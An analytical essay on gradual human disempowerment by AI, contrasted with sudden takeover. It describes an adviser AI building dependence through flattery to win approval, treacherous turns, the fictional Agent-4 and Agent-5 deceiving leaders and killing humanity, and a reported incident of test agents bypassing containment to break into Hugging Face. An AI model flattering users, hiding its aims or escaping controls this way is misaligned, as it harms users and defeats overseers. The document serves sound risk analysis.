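Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses a mathematical model to show how people could lose much of their practical ability to ignore an AI system that can only give advice. Their freedom to ignore it is why such a system seems safe. Oberman gives the example of a driver who checks the suggested route at first but stops because it is usually right. A year later, the driver follows it turn by turn and could not work out the way alone.

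In the model, a person's reliance is the share of their behaviour that follows the advice. In each round, the adviser can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that makes the person more dependent, perhaps through flattery. Each answer of the second kind closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the person's current reliance and total reliance. If that fraction is 1%, someone who follows the advice 20% of the time will follow it 20.8% of the time after one such answer. Reliance can fade when the adviser stops encouraging it.

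The adviser's objective is approval. A message that builds dependence gets a little less approval now but more in every later round. This follows from the model's assumption that people who rely on an adviser question it less and rate it more highly. Whether the later gains outweigh the initial loss depends on how long the relationship lasts.

In Oberman's worked example, an adviser that sends a message to build dependence immediately loses 0.1 points of approval. It then gains at most 0.01 points per round, with each later round counting for 5% less than the one before. In a session of 15 rounds, the 14 rounds after the first message return about 0.097 points, which is less than the loss, so the adviser does best by always giving the most helpful answer. With 16 rounds, the return is about 0.102 points, so the same adviser with the same objective does better by building dependence.

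An agency that tested this adviser only on the day it was installed would miss the danger, because no single message has much effect. A fixed limit on the adviser's influence would help by restricting how much more control the person could lose. Resetting the relationship often enough, for example by wiping the adviser's memory, could remove the incentive to build dependence. Neither measure would undo the effects of advice that people have already followed or restore lost skills, which the model leaves out.

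The result depends on the model's assumptions and does not show that any government's adviser behaves this way. The ratings of Claude conversations fit the assumption that people may reward an adviser for influencing them. The Los Angeles pilot fits the model less well, because Digital Government Hub reports that caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less without continued support from their organisations. The model also allows only for following the advice or ignoring it, whereas a good minister might ask why the system recommended closing a hospital, learn that the hospital has too few nurses, and decide to hire some.

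### When thinking looks like a waste of time

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes a similar feedback loop in whole governments. Policy myopia is the habit of dealing with visible crises while neglecting slower dangers. Sahoo imagines a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In that future, AI systems decide which news people see, and constant outrage makes careful human discussion look like a delay. Governments respond by delegating more decisions to AI. With less practice, officials get worse at making decisions themselves, which gives governments another reason to delegate.

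Suppose a parliamentary committee spends six weeks examining a hospital plan that an AI system drafted in an afternoon. It finds nothing wrong, so the six weeks look like a waste, and the next committee gets three. With less time, that committee is less likely to find any mistakes, and after a few years somebody proposes abolishing the examination. Each cut seems reasonable if people measure only how long the committee takes.

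Sahoo also uses equations to model the loop and estimate when a government could no longer practically recover its abilities. The main estimate is 15 to 20 years. It assumes that delegation erodes 8% of officials' ability a year, with a further 9% rate of loss for abilities they do not use. The first rate alone would leave them with about 43% of their original ability after ten years. With slower rates, the estimate is 40 to 50 years, and with faster ones it is 8 to 12. Sahoo took the rates from research on subjects such as outsourcing and forgetting, not from governments run by AGI, so the dates are not forecasts.

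The historical evidence for the model is weak. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation, and takes this as a sign that governments fail to rebuild abilities they have neglected. But Sahoo also says the 2007 figure was about 86% of all federal spending, which was actually around $2.7 trillion, so the $150 billion and the 86% cannot both be right. Even if the figures were correct, they would reflect budget decisions made by people, not AI.

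The loop is more convincing than the dates given for it. It works if a government counts the hours its officials spend thinking but not the mistakes they prevent, and prevented mistakes are much harder to count.

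## How could AI rule in fact while people rule in name?

A government can hand over a lot of work and still answer to its people, because ministers have to win elections and even a dictator needs soldiers who obey and workers who turn up. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken both constraints. People would still vote and ministers would still sign laws, but with little effect on what the state did.

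Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and markets now serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly, partly because people control them explicitly by voting, striking or boycotting companies. But institutions also depend on people's labour, taxes and cooperation, so they have to look after people to some extent even when nobody is trying to steer them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is the main reason states serve their people, and that people overlook it because it has always been there.

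A government that wants modern factories and a modern army needs people who can read, so it has a reason to build schools whether or not its citizens can vote. Kulveit and colleagues write that autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped lead to democracy about two generations later. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud called liberal democracy a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete.

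AI that can do people's work removes the need for those people. It also weakens the explicit controls, such as strikes, which achieve little if the employer can carry on without the strikers. AI may also make existing bad incentives more harmful. For example, a benefits office saves money whenever someone entitled to a payment gives up on the form. Human staff may exploit this half-heartedly because they have to face the applicants, but an AI system told to cut costs might find every question that makes people give up.

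### Who pays for the state?

Workers have received around 60% of America's gross domestic product (GDP) for over a century. Imagine a country that starts with the same share and taxes all income at 30%. AI then takes over most jobs, the economy triples, and workers' share falls to 10%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | $1,000 billion | $3,000 billion |
| Wages | $600 billion | $300 billion |
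| Tax revenue | $300 billion | $900 billion |
| Tax paid on wages | $180 billion | $90 billion |
| Workers' share of revenue | 60% | 10% |

With one tax rate on all income, workers' share of revenue equals their share of income, so it falls from 60% to 10% whether or not the economy grows. If half the workers had gone on strike before the change, the government would have lost at least 30% of its revenue, and probably more, because their employers would have stopped making money too. Afterwards, the same strike would cost it 5%. Even if wages disappeared, the government would still collect $810 billion, far more than when everyone worked.

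Ministers in this country might still treat workers well. They could spend the extra money on pensions and hospitals, and in a healthy democracy voters would insist on it. But workers would have to rely on their votes and officials' goodwill, since a government that neglected them would lose little money. The change might also take a while. Many governments tax wages more heavily than profits, so falling wages would leave them short of money and give them a strong reason to keep people in work until they found a way to tax AI companies.

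### What oil money does to governments

Some governments already get most of their revenue from sources other than their citizens' work, usually oil. Political scientists call these rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues treat them as a precedent. People who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its oil money to keep the army and the rich loyal.

Researchers disagree about how strong this effect is. Ross reviewed the field in *Politics of the resource curse* and found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, found no such link. They followed each country over time, and growing dependence on oil or minerals was not associated with a loss of democracy. Earlier researchers had mostly compared countries with one another, which can mislead because Saudi Arabia,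 for example, differs from Denmark in many ways besides its oil.

*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2012) re-examined a later version of that analysis, which used data from 1800 onwards. It accepted that oil might have made no difference before the 1970s, but found that oil has clearly hindered moves to democracy since about 1980. It attributes this change to governments in developing countries, which in the 1970s captured profits that had mostly gone to foreign companies. That fits the argument about AI rather well, since oil seems to matter politically once it pays for the government. The dispute has continued, and some scholars doubt that any general rule connects oil and democracy.

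Even if oil keeps autocrats in power, low taxes may not be the reason. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, an earlier paper by Ross, tested this "rentier effect" as one of three possible explanations. The debate is also mostly about autocracies that fail to become democracies. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and it remains one, so countries with strong democratic institutions may cope better with money from AI than the comparison with oil suggests.

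AI could also make a government depend even less on its people than oil has, because oil states still need human soldiers, police and clerks. But AI companies, unlike oilfields, can move abroad, so a government that relied on taxes from a few of them might have to please them to keep them. The United Arab Emirates, which has the most ambitious plan for AI in government, charges no personal income tax, so its citizens had little influence over it as taxpayers long before AI arrived.

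### Soldiers, police and judges

Because people staff the army and the police, a government that does too much harm to the groups its soldiers come from risks losing their support. The soldiers may overthrow it, or stand aside while somebody else does. They can also refuse orders. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow, but commandos refused to storm the parliament building where the plotters' opponents had gathered, and the coup collapsed within days.

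Soldiers may refuse to attack a crowd that includes their relatives, a reason that doesn't apply to drones. Kulveit and colleagues argue that with enough automated weapons and surveillance, a government could stop a protest before it began and would no longer have to fear revolution as its citizens' last resort. An AI system can also refuse orders, but whoever trains it decides which orders it refuses.

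Citizens and even generals might not notice the change as it happened. An officer who once chose each target might start approving targets that an AI system had chosen, and later approve them in batches. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people could lose control so subtly that they notice only after they have ceded their authority. It calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment in military systems, which would be a first step towards measuring it.

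The law also depends on people at every stage. Parliament makes the rules, and a housing officer decides whether to accept a form that came two days late because the applicant was in hospital. AI could take over drafting laws, interpreting them and deciding cases. Kulveit and colleagues add that laws might become too complex for people to follow, since AI systems can work with rules that no person has time to read. A tenant might need one AI system to explain why another had refused her application. AI could also make the law easier to use, as it did for the caseworkers in Los Angeles.

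In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, crime and corruption are low and public services work well. People still vote, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them, and what existing laws mean. Oversight boards still meet, but they rely on other AI systems to check the ones politicians use. If the public and the AI systems never disagreed about anything important, it would be hard to tell which of them ruled.

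### Companies that trade with one another

A similar change could happen in the economy. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of the risks that AI poses to whole societies, includes a fictional story about a "production web", a group of automated companies that need no people.

The story starts with software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions to its managers. Eventually the managers find that it can do almost their entire job. Another version writes software, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, machines can do nearly any work. Most people are better off at this stage, because goods are cheaper and many of those who lose their jobs get generous severance pay.

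The automated companies negotiate faster than companies run by people, so they prefer to do business with one another. Companies that keep human staff cannot match their prices and go out of business. Eventually the automated companies in materials, construction, power, freight and manufacturing supply one another with everything they need and could keep operating without human customers.

Companies now have to consider what households want, because consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP. If that share fell to 5%, every household could stop buying and 95% of the demand would remain.

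Nobody in the story plans this. The software has learned its aims by imitating human executives, so each company pursues some mixture of profit, size, market share and status. Regulators cannot follow the records, and board members cannot tell whether the companies still serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, people depend on the companies for their basic needs, and the companies are using up farmland and drinking water. Even a successful shutdown would bring decades of hardship.

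Critch and Russell cite the "flash crash" of 2010 as a real example of automated systems causing harm together. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and erased more than $1 trillion from the US stock market within minutes, and people then reversed the damage. The crash shows that automated systems can jointly do something that none of their owners wanted. It is much weaker evidence that companies could supply all of one another's needs without people, which no group of companies has yet done. Critch and Russell also say little about shareholders, who might sell their shares or demand a change of course if they still owned the companies.

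### Why one part of society may not rescue another

If the economy stopped serving people, the state might step in, and if the state stopped serving them, public opinion might force it to change. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these remedies would work, because each relies more heavily on an institution that AI is also weakening.

A government might respond to falling wages by taxing AI to pay everyone an income. Nobody would go hungry, but citizens who used to support the government would now depend on it. They would lose some of their economic power over the state, and the state could pressure them by threatening to stop the payments.

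A government that regulates what people read and watch to protect them from manipulative AI also gains more power over what they believe, including what they believe about the government. Giving voters more direct power would avoid this, but would leave the state more exposed if AI systems were shaping voters' opinions.

The worst ideologies have usually died out because they ruined or killed their followers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this limit on culture would no longer apply if AI systems could keep an ideology going without human followers.

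Those who hold power in one area can also use it to gain power in another. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence lawmakers and public opinion. AI companies have a similar reason to lobby against regulation, and if they succeed, they will have more money for lobbying.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes matters worse. In their account, society slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition, although people have often organised against changes they disliked. Jedlička adds that people will respond to what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could set off a political upheaval before anyone has built it.

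Resistance sometimes works, as when lawyers and a court brought down Australia's Robodebt scheme. But the lawyers, the judge and the officials who gave way were all people. Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to get harder as institutions need people less, so early opposition would have a much better chance than late opposition. Jedlička's criticism gives reason to think a smooth handover is less likely, but it doesn't show that the future is safer, because a conflict over AI could also end badly.

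### When would the loss be permanent?

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count human disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to restore it. Delegating to AI, depending on it or temporarily losing control is not enough. People must be able to challenge decisions, change the objectives and revise the arrangement, but they do not have to supervise every decision or understand every machine.

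Sienicki and Sienicki therefore separate the influence people have today from their chance of keeping or regaining it. Under German occupation in 1943, for example, the Dutch had almost no say in how their country was run, yet they held free elections in 1946. The council in the imaginary city could be in the opposite position. It might get its way in every disagreement with its AI system this year but have little hope of managing without the system, because its last planner has retired.

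People have often removed bad governments by refusing to work, refusing to pay taxes, or persuading soldiers not to shoot. These methods work because governments need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI removed all three needs, people could lose their influence and their means of recovering it at the same time. The Dutch also had allies abroad, but if the loss were worldwide, nobody outside could help.

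The hardest part of the argument to establish is that people would lose their influence permanently. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, people might fail to recover it by a certain date and still recover it later. The claim can't be tested against history, because every government so far has needed people. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible", but they also say that researchers still have to find the thresholds beyond which human influence would be critically weakened.

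### Would obedient AI warn its users?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the work of Kulveit and colleagues, Tom Davidson finds it hard to see how people at the top, such as Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI labs, could lose power in this way. By his count, a few dozen people control the leading countries and AI companies. He argues that if their AI does what they want, they can ask it whether they are about to lose power and get a truthful answer. They would then have every reason to stop, and because they deal with one another repeatedly, they should be able to reach an agreement and keep it.

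In a reply beneath the notes, Kulveit argued that leaders control their institutions much less than this assumes. His example was Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that have collected customs duties since about the 13th century. Kings once had a lot of say over the duties and could spend the money. The authority still collects money in the king's name, but he now has hardly any say over it.

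Kulveit expects AI systems in a government to serve the institution, as its staff do now. If they serve the state in general, he thinks no human will have much real power over them, and officials will merely sign things. If they serve the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, which officials and citizens would resist. Davidson asked why officials would not see this coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI system devoted to the state would not pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people.

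Another commenter pointed out a weakness in the example of the king. English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. Later kings gave up their remaining power partly because they knew what had happened to these two. On this reading, the equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover in a few countries followed by peaceful surrender in the rest, which is much closer to a sudden loss of control.

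Kulveit and Davidson also mean different things by "aligned". Kulveit means AI that does roughly what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, and he does not think such AI would prevent gradual disempowerment. He accepts that AI would prevent it if the AI pursued what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment would be much less worrying with even the first kind of AI than with AI that seeks power. Mowshowitz is closer to Kulveit. He expects people to keep giving power away voluntarily even if AI serves its users and developers faithfully, and thinks humanity would be unlikely to survive for long afterwards.

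Ordinary citizens may not have AI advisers as good as their government's. Duvenaud expects governments to keep the most capable models for themselves, because they will not want citizens to have AI that could organise an effective protest or a coup.

### Who would own the machines?

Davidson is also unconvinced that humanity would lose control of the economy. Wages may disappear, but profits will go to whoever owns the machines, and by default the owners are people. They can have AI invest for them, so they don't have to fall behind for lack of skill. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between them might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax any surplus heavily.

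Kulveit replied that it is hard to own a share of everything while the economy is changing fast. A fund that holds all of today's companies may miss the ones that matter in ten years. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, another writer on AI, who points out that the English landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Suppose a landowner has £1 million in a country worth £1 billion. If the land keeps its value while new factories raise the total to £10 billion, the landowner is as rich as before but owns 0.01% of the country instead of 0.1%.

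Owners also need a state that enforces their rights. Davidson answered that this is already true. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf said that relying on the state would matter more if people had no wages, because a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. They also noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way, at the time, to invest in leading AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Davidson's side pointed out that AI systems would face the same restrictions, so the restrictions mainly help the people who are allowed to invest.

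Davidson seems to have the stronger argument about humanity as a whole. Kulveit and his defenders give reasons why many owners might lose out, but they don't explain in detail how all of them would. Davidson's argument is little comfort to people who own nothing, and he doesn't present it as one. He expects extreme concentration of power to be a serious risk. Competition could strip most people of influence while a small group of owners, executives and officials kept theirs, without anyone having to break the law. He guesses that properly aligned AI disempowering all humans is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

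This matters for the second claim in the chain, that AI systems come to rule in fact. If 40 people rule through obedient machines, that claim is false, and everyone else has to worry about what those 40 people want. A citizen who owns no shares and whose vote no longer changes anything might not notice much difference between rule by those people and rule by AI.

### Is there time to fix it, and should people want to?

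Davidson argues that gradual disempowerment would give people time to respond. Once it had started, they would understand it much better and could set millions of AI systems to work on it at more than 100 times human speed. He also doubts that AI would remain slightly misaligned for long. AI that is aligned enough to help with alignment research will help to improve its successors, while AI that is misaligned enough to sabotage the research poses the more familiar danger of AI that seeks power.

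The early signs could be misleading, however. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for some time as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. A government that waited for wages to fall before acting would first have seen years of rising wages. Meanwhile, businesses and students may stop paying for training in jobs they expect AI to do, which leaves fewer people able to take the work back.

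Davidson also tried to build the best case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. People prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger, so companies gradually stop offering versions that tell the truth about it. The blocs cannot agree to slow down, because each would have to let a rival's AI inspect its systems, and none of them trusts a rival's AI to do that. In the end, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that puts more than 99% of the resources it handles into its own purposes, which are worthless to people.

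One step in this story has some support. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, users tended to approve of risky answers unless they later regretted them. Davidson found the whole story coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. He thinks that AI, which has to be truthful where people can check its answers, might well stay truthful on questions where they can't.

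Davidson goes further and says that refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that leaving big decisions to them when trustworthy AI is available would be like leaving those decisions to a ten-year-old. Kulveit replies that anyone who recommends handing over control should be clear about whom the AI would serve.

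The two sides disagree less here than they seem to. Kulveit and colleagues accept that government by AI could bring lower crime and better services, and Davidson wants strong evidence of deep alignment before people stop trying to keep AI from replacing them. Neither has said how a government would get that evidence. Until a government has it, delegating power is safer than abdicating it, because the government may have misjudged its AI system.

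### Would a peaceful decline be so bad?

Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, questions whether a loss of relative power would be bad. The aristocracy lost influence during the Industrial Revolution, but individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse, and most other people gained. Barnett thinks people could likewise prosper alongside more powerful AI systems, as long as both sides trade and respect the law. Retired people already live on savings, investments and state pensions. Each person is also far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet most people do not live in fear of it because the law protects them. Barnett adds that AI systems may have interests that matter morally, in which case a future that belonged largely to them could still be good.

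People can lose a great deal of relative power while getting much richer. Suppose people own 90% of all wealth and AI systems own 10%. If people's wealth grows by 3% a year and the AI systems' by 6%, after a century people will be 19 times as rich but will own only 34% of the total.

Another reader of Barnett's argument similarly suggested that AI systems would eventually own nearly everything if they earned better investment returns than people. The reader doubted that legal rights would protect people, since chimpanzees could not have used such rights to keep humans out of their forests.

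Kulveit and colleagues would still count the comfortable version as an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct the world's resources towards their own ends. They also doubt that it would stay comfortable. AI systems might bid up the price of land and energy, as Moravec expected of robot industries, and being 19 times richer would not help someone whose rent had risen a hundredfold. Above all, Barnett relies on courts and police to protect people's property when people might no longer staff either. Many British aristocrats kept their estates because the law went on protecting them, while Russian aristocrats lost theirs when the new government abolished private ownership of land in 1917.

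## How does this differ from a sudden loss of control?

In a sudden takeover, an AI system seizes power that nobody has handed to it. It becomes strong enough to defeat anyone who might stop it, and people may not realise they are in a fight until they have lost.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky did most to develop this scenario. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, credits Yudkowsky with exploring it first, in informal writing, and Bostrom with making it systematic. In 2002 Bostrom warned that the creators of the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might mistakenly give it goals that led it to wipe out humanity. In his best-known example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has reason to kill people, though it bears them no ill will, because they might switch it off and their bodies could be turned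 into more paperclips.

A system with bad goals would have a reason to behave well while people can still retrain it or shut it down, and to act on those goals only later. Bostrom called this later change in behaviour the "treacherous turn". If he is right, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that a system is trustworthy, because an untrustworthy system that is waiting would also pass.

The system might also become powerful very quickly. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Ten thousand copies would do the work of a million researchers. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. Hendrycks and colleagues think people would probably lose control of this process if they ran it at full speed.

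Some experts find the whole scenario implausible, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

### The two routes compared

| | Slow delegation | Sudden takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Years or decades | Perhaps days or months, though the system may prepare for longer |
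| Does any AI need hostile or hidden aims? | No | It needs aims that conflict with people's, and probably hides them |
| Is a single system in charge? | Usually not. Many systems work in many offices | Usually one system, or several acting together |
| Who consents? | Officials, voters and customers, one step at a time | Nobody |
| Warning signs | Many, but most look like improvements | Few if the system hides its aims well. Weaker systems may try and fail first |
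| Is there a moment to resist? | No obvious one, though people have years in which to do it | Before the system is strong enough. Afterwards it may be too late |
| Which remedies help? | Keeping skilled staff, limiting what AI may decide, measuring dependence | Testing for hidden aims, isolating systems, controlling the development of the most powerful ones |

The biggest practical difference is that the government consents to a gradual handover. Better passwords and stricter isolation can stop a system that nobody has authorised, but not one that drafts the budget because the cabinet asked it to.

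Researchers often call the two routes passive and active loss of control. In the passive kind, people delegate important decisions to AI because they trust it or have to keep up with competitors. In the active kind, AI systems evade or oppose human oversight. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) traces this division to the 2025 edition of Bengio's report.

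The 2026 edition's chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind. A footnote distinguishes the passive kind and refers to a chapter on human autonomy, which discusses similar problems. For example, doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours on their own after some months of using AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers both kinds and mentions gradual disempowerment by name.

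How reassuring the evidence looks depends on how loss of control is defined. According to Bengio's February 2026 report, AI systems did not yet have the abilities that would enable loss of control, such as carrying out long plans and evading oversight. But an AI system could take over a council's planning department without any of those abilities, if it did the paperwork well enough for the council to stop employing planners.

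### A whimper or a bang

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered two stories to replace the usual picture of a malicious machine that takes everyone by surprise. He called them "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang".

In a gradual handover, AI makes people much better at reaching goals they can easily measure, and the goals they cannot measure fall behind. Suppose a police force tells an AI system to reduce complaints and make residents feel safe. At first the system does this by preventing burglaries. Once the easy improvements run out, it may score better by hiding the force's failures and making it harder to complain. Officials notice and choose a better measure, which works for a while. Eventually correcting the measures becomes too complicated for people, so they automate that too.

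Christiano expected that there would be no moment when everyone agreed things had gone wrong. People would be getting richer, and experts would reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' aims were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A country that slowed down would fall behind the others.

The sudden loss of control starts with how developers train AI. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that seeks influence for itself will score well because good performance gets it more influence. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, they also teach influence-seeking systems to seem nice. Christiano was unsure how often training would produce such systems. He thought it very plausible that this would happen by default, and possible that it would happen nearly every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

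These systems would be useful for years. Society would come to rely on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together. After that, the systems would have less reason to cooperate. A war or a serious cyberattack might set off the first failures, which would cause others. People might get little warning, because the better they were at stopping small failures, the fewer medium-sized ones they would see.

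Christiano also described a quiet version of this ending. A general gives an order and finds that the automated army ignores it. The government tries to respond, but its response depends on automated systems too.

Both of Christiano's stories begin with delegation, but they differ in whether the AI systems want influence for themselves. That makes the whimper very close to gradual disempowerment, while the bang is a sudden takeover that only becomes possible after a slow handover. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why people could not simply undo the handover. If they had delegated work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, nearly everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that did not want to go back, and together they would be strong enough to refuse.

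### When the slow route ends in a crash

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risk. A decisive catastrophe comes from a single superintelligence whose influence spreads through every part of society, unchecked and ever faster. An accumulative catastrophe comes from many ordinary AI systems that each damage particular parts of society. The damage builds up until society collapses after an event that it would have survived if it were healthier.

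Her example, in which no AI system ever rules, is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. People no longer trust official information, so governments cannot organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

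Kulveit and colleagues also describe a slow disaster, but theirs could happen while everything works smoothly. Someone watching for Kasirzadeh's disaster would look for blackouts, market crashes and falling trust, and might see none of them in a country where AI ran excellent public services and people had lost all influence. Detecting the two disasters therefore requires different warning systems.

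One objection to Kasirzadeh is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is much more connected, citing how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that damage can spread fast, but weaker evidence that it would be permanent, since most economies recovered.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes an "erosion of control" that is closer to gradual disempowerment. In this scenario, AI systems start by writing emails, go on to supervise departments, and finally manage supply chains that no person could follow. Switching them off would then be like switching off the electricity grid. Hendrycks and colleagues write that control disappears through "small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money.

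*Superintelligence Strategy* mainly addresses faster dangers than a gradual handover. In its account, states will deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that looks dangerous. Sabotaging a rival's data centre would not stop a state's own tax office from becoming more dependent on AI.

Kasirzadeh also thinks the two kinds of risk need different remedies. For decisive risk, she recommends central control like that over nuclear weapons, with international monitoring and emergency plans. For accumulative risk, she wants many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do. The remedies can work against each other. Christiano argued that once AI systems are smarter than people, only other AI systems will be able to monitor them for hidden aims. A government that relied on AI monitors would be safer from a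 sudden takeover if the monitors were trustworthy, but it would also have handed its oversight to AI.

### Trust first, takeover later

According to Bengio's report, an active loss of control would require AI systems that are able to undermine human control, are inclined to do it, and have the opportunity because of how people have deployed them. The opportunity depends on how important the systems around the AI are, what the AI can access, and what it has permission to do. An AI system that runs a country's payments has far more opportunity than a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits.

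Slow delegation can make a takeover more likely. Suppose a hostile AI system in a laboratory has to escape, get money, gain control of important machinery, and then keep people from shutting it down. If it has a 50% chance at each stage, it succeeds about 6% of the time. If a government has already connected it to the outside world, given it a budget and put it in charge of the machinery, only the last stage is left, and its chance rises to 50%. These figures are invented, but the chance of success rises whenever people remove obstacles that a takeover would otherwise have to overcome.

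The "race" ending of AI 2027, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, follows this path in detail. In September 2027, researchers at OpenBrain, an imaginary American company, find signs that their best system, Agent-4, is working against them. A Chinese rival is only two months behind, so a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to it.

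Officials give Agent-5 access to the government, so it does not have to break in. By the end of 2027, cabinet members and military leaders can consult it directly, and most people with access talk to it for hours a day. It might already be able to launch a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it keeps giving useful advice and gains more authority. The next year it persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, and they overcome their reluctance to take humans out of the loop. China's AI persuades its own government in the same way. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace both systems with a shared one that will supposedly serve everybody, but it inherits the old systems' aims.

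For a while, life is very good. Poverty ends, most diseases have cures, and people who have lost their jobs receive luxurious incomes. Leaders still appear to lead. In mid-2030 the AI decides that people are taking up space it could use for factories and solar panels. It kills them with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. By then its factories and solar panels cover prairies and icecaps, so the environment is harmed too.

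Most of the victims die within hours, but people lose control much earlier. The narrator says December 2027 was probably the last month when they had a plausible chance of keeping it. For the next two and a half years, they are at the mercy of a system that most of them have come to trust.

Because this is a story, it shows how the two routes could join but not how likely that is. It also has an ending in which the committee slows down and people stay in charge. The race ending depends on an AI that has hidden aims and keeps evading the people who look for them. Without those aims, the same events might lead to the comfortable dependence that Barnett expects.

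Hidden aims would also defeat Davidson's argument that leaders can ask their AI whether they are about to lose power, because Agent-5 would lie to them. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responded to the scenario by recommending that individuals have their own locally run AI that is loyal to them. Kokotajlo replied in a comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that in this ending nobody works out how to make AI loyal to anyone until it is too late.

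More competition might help if one company's AI exposed another's. AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a version of the story in which OpenBrain has two rivals only a month behind, a premise based on the competition between several companies for the lead at the start of 2026. But rival AIs may also make a deal at people's expense, as the American and Chinese systems do in the original story.

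### Why people noticed the Hugging Face break-in

A limited loss of control happened in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that about 700 agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days. They gained access to five customer datasets.

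Five months earlier, Bengio's report had concluded that agents could not yet work on their own for long enough to cause a serious loss of control. The break-in suggests that this conclusion was quickly becoming outdated. Even so, people regained control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* describes one scheme that grades such events by how severe they are and how hard they are to stop. On that scale, the break-in was at most a "bounded" loss of control, meaning one that does serious harm but that people can end.

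The response to the attack was fast. The attack began on July 9, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI published a report on it on August 26. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their own findings the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after six days of work at OpenAI's premises. California announced an investigation in September and sued the company on November 16, little more than four months after the attack began. The state's attorney general called it "entirely foreseeable", Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

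This was possible partly because Hugging Face was a separate organisation with its own reasons to investigate and complain. The agents had also committed what anybody would recognise as a break-in, on known dates. California could name a defendant and a law, and ask for $2,500 for each violation.

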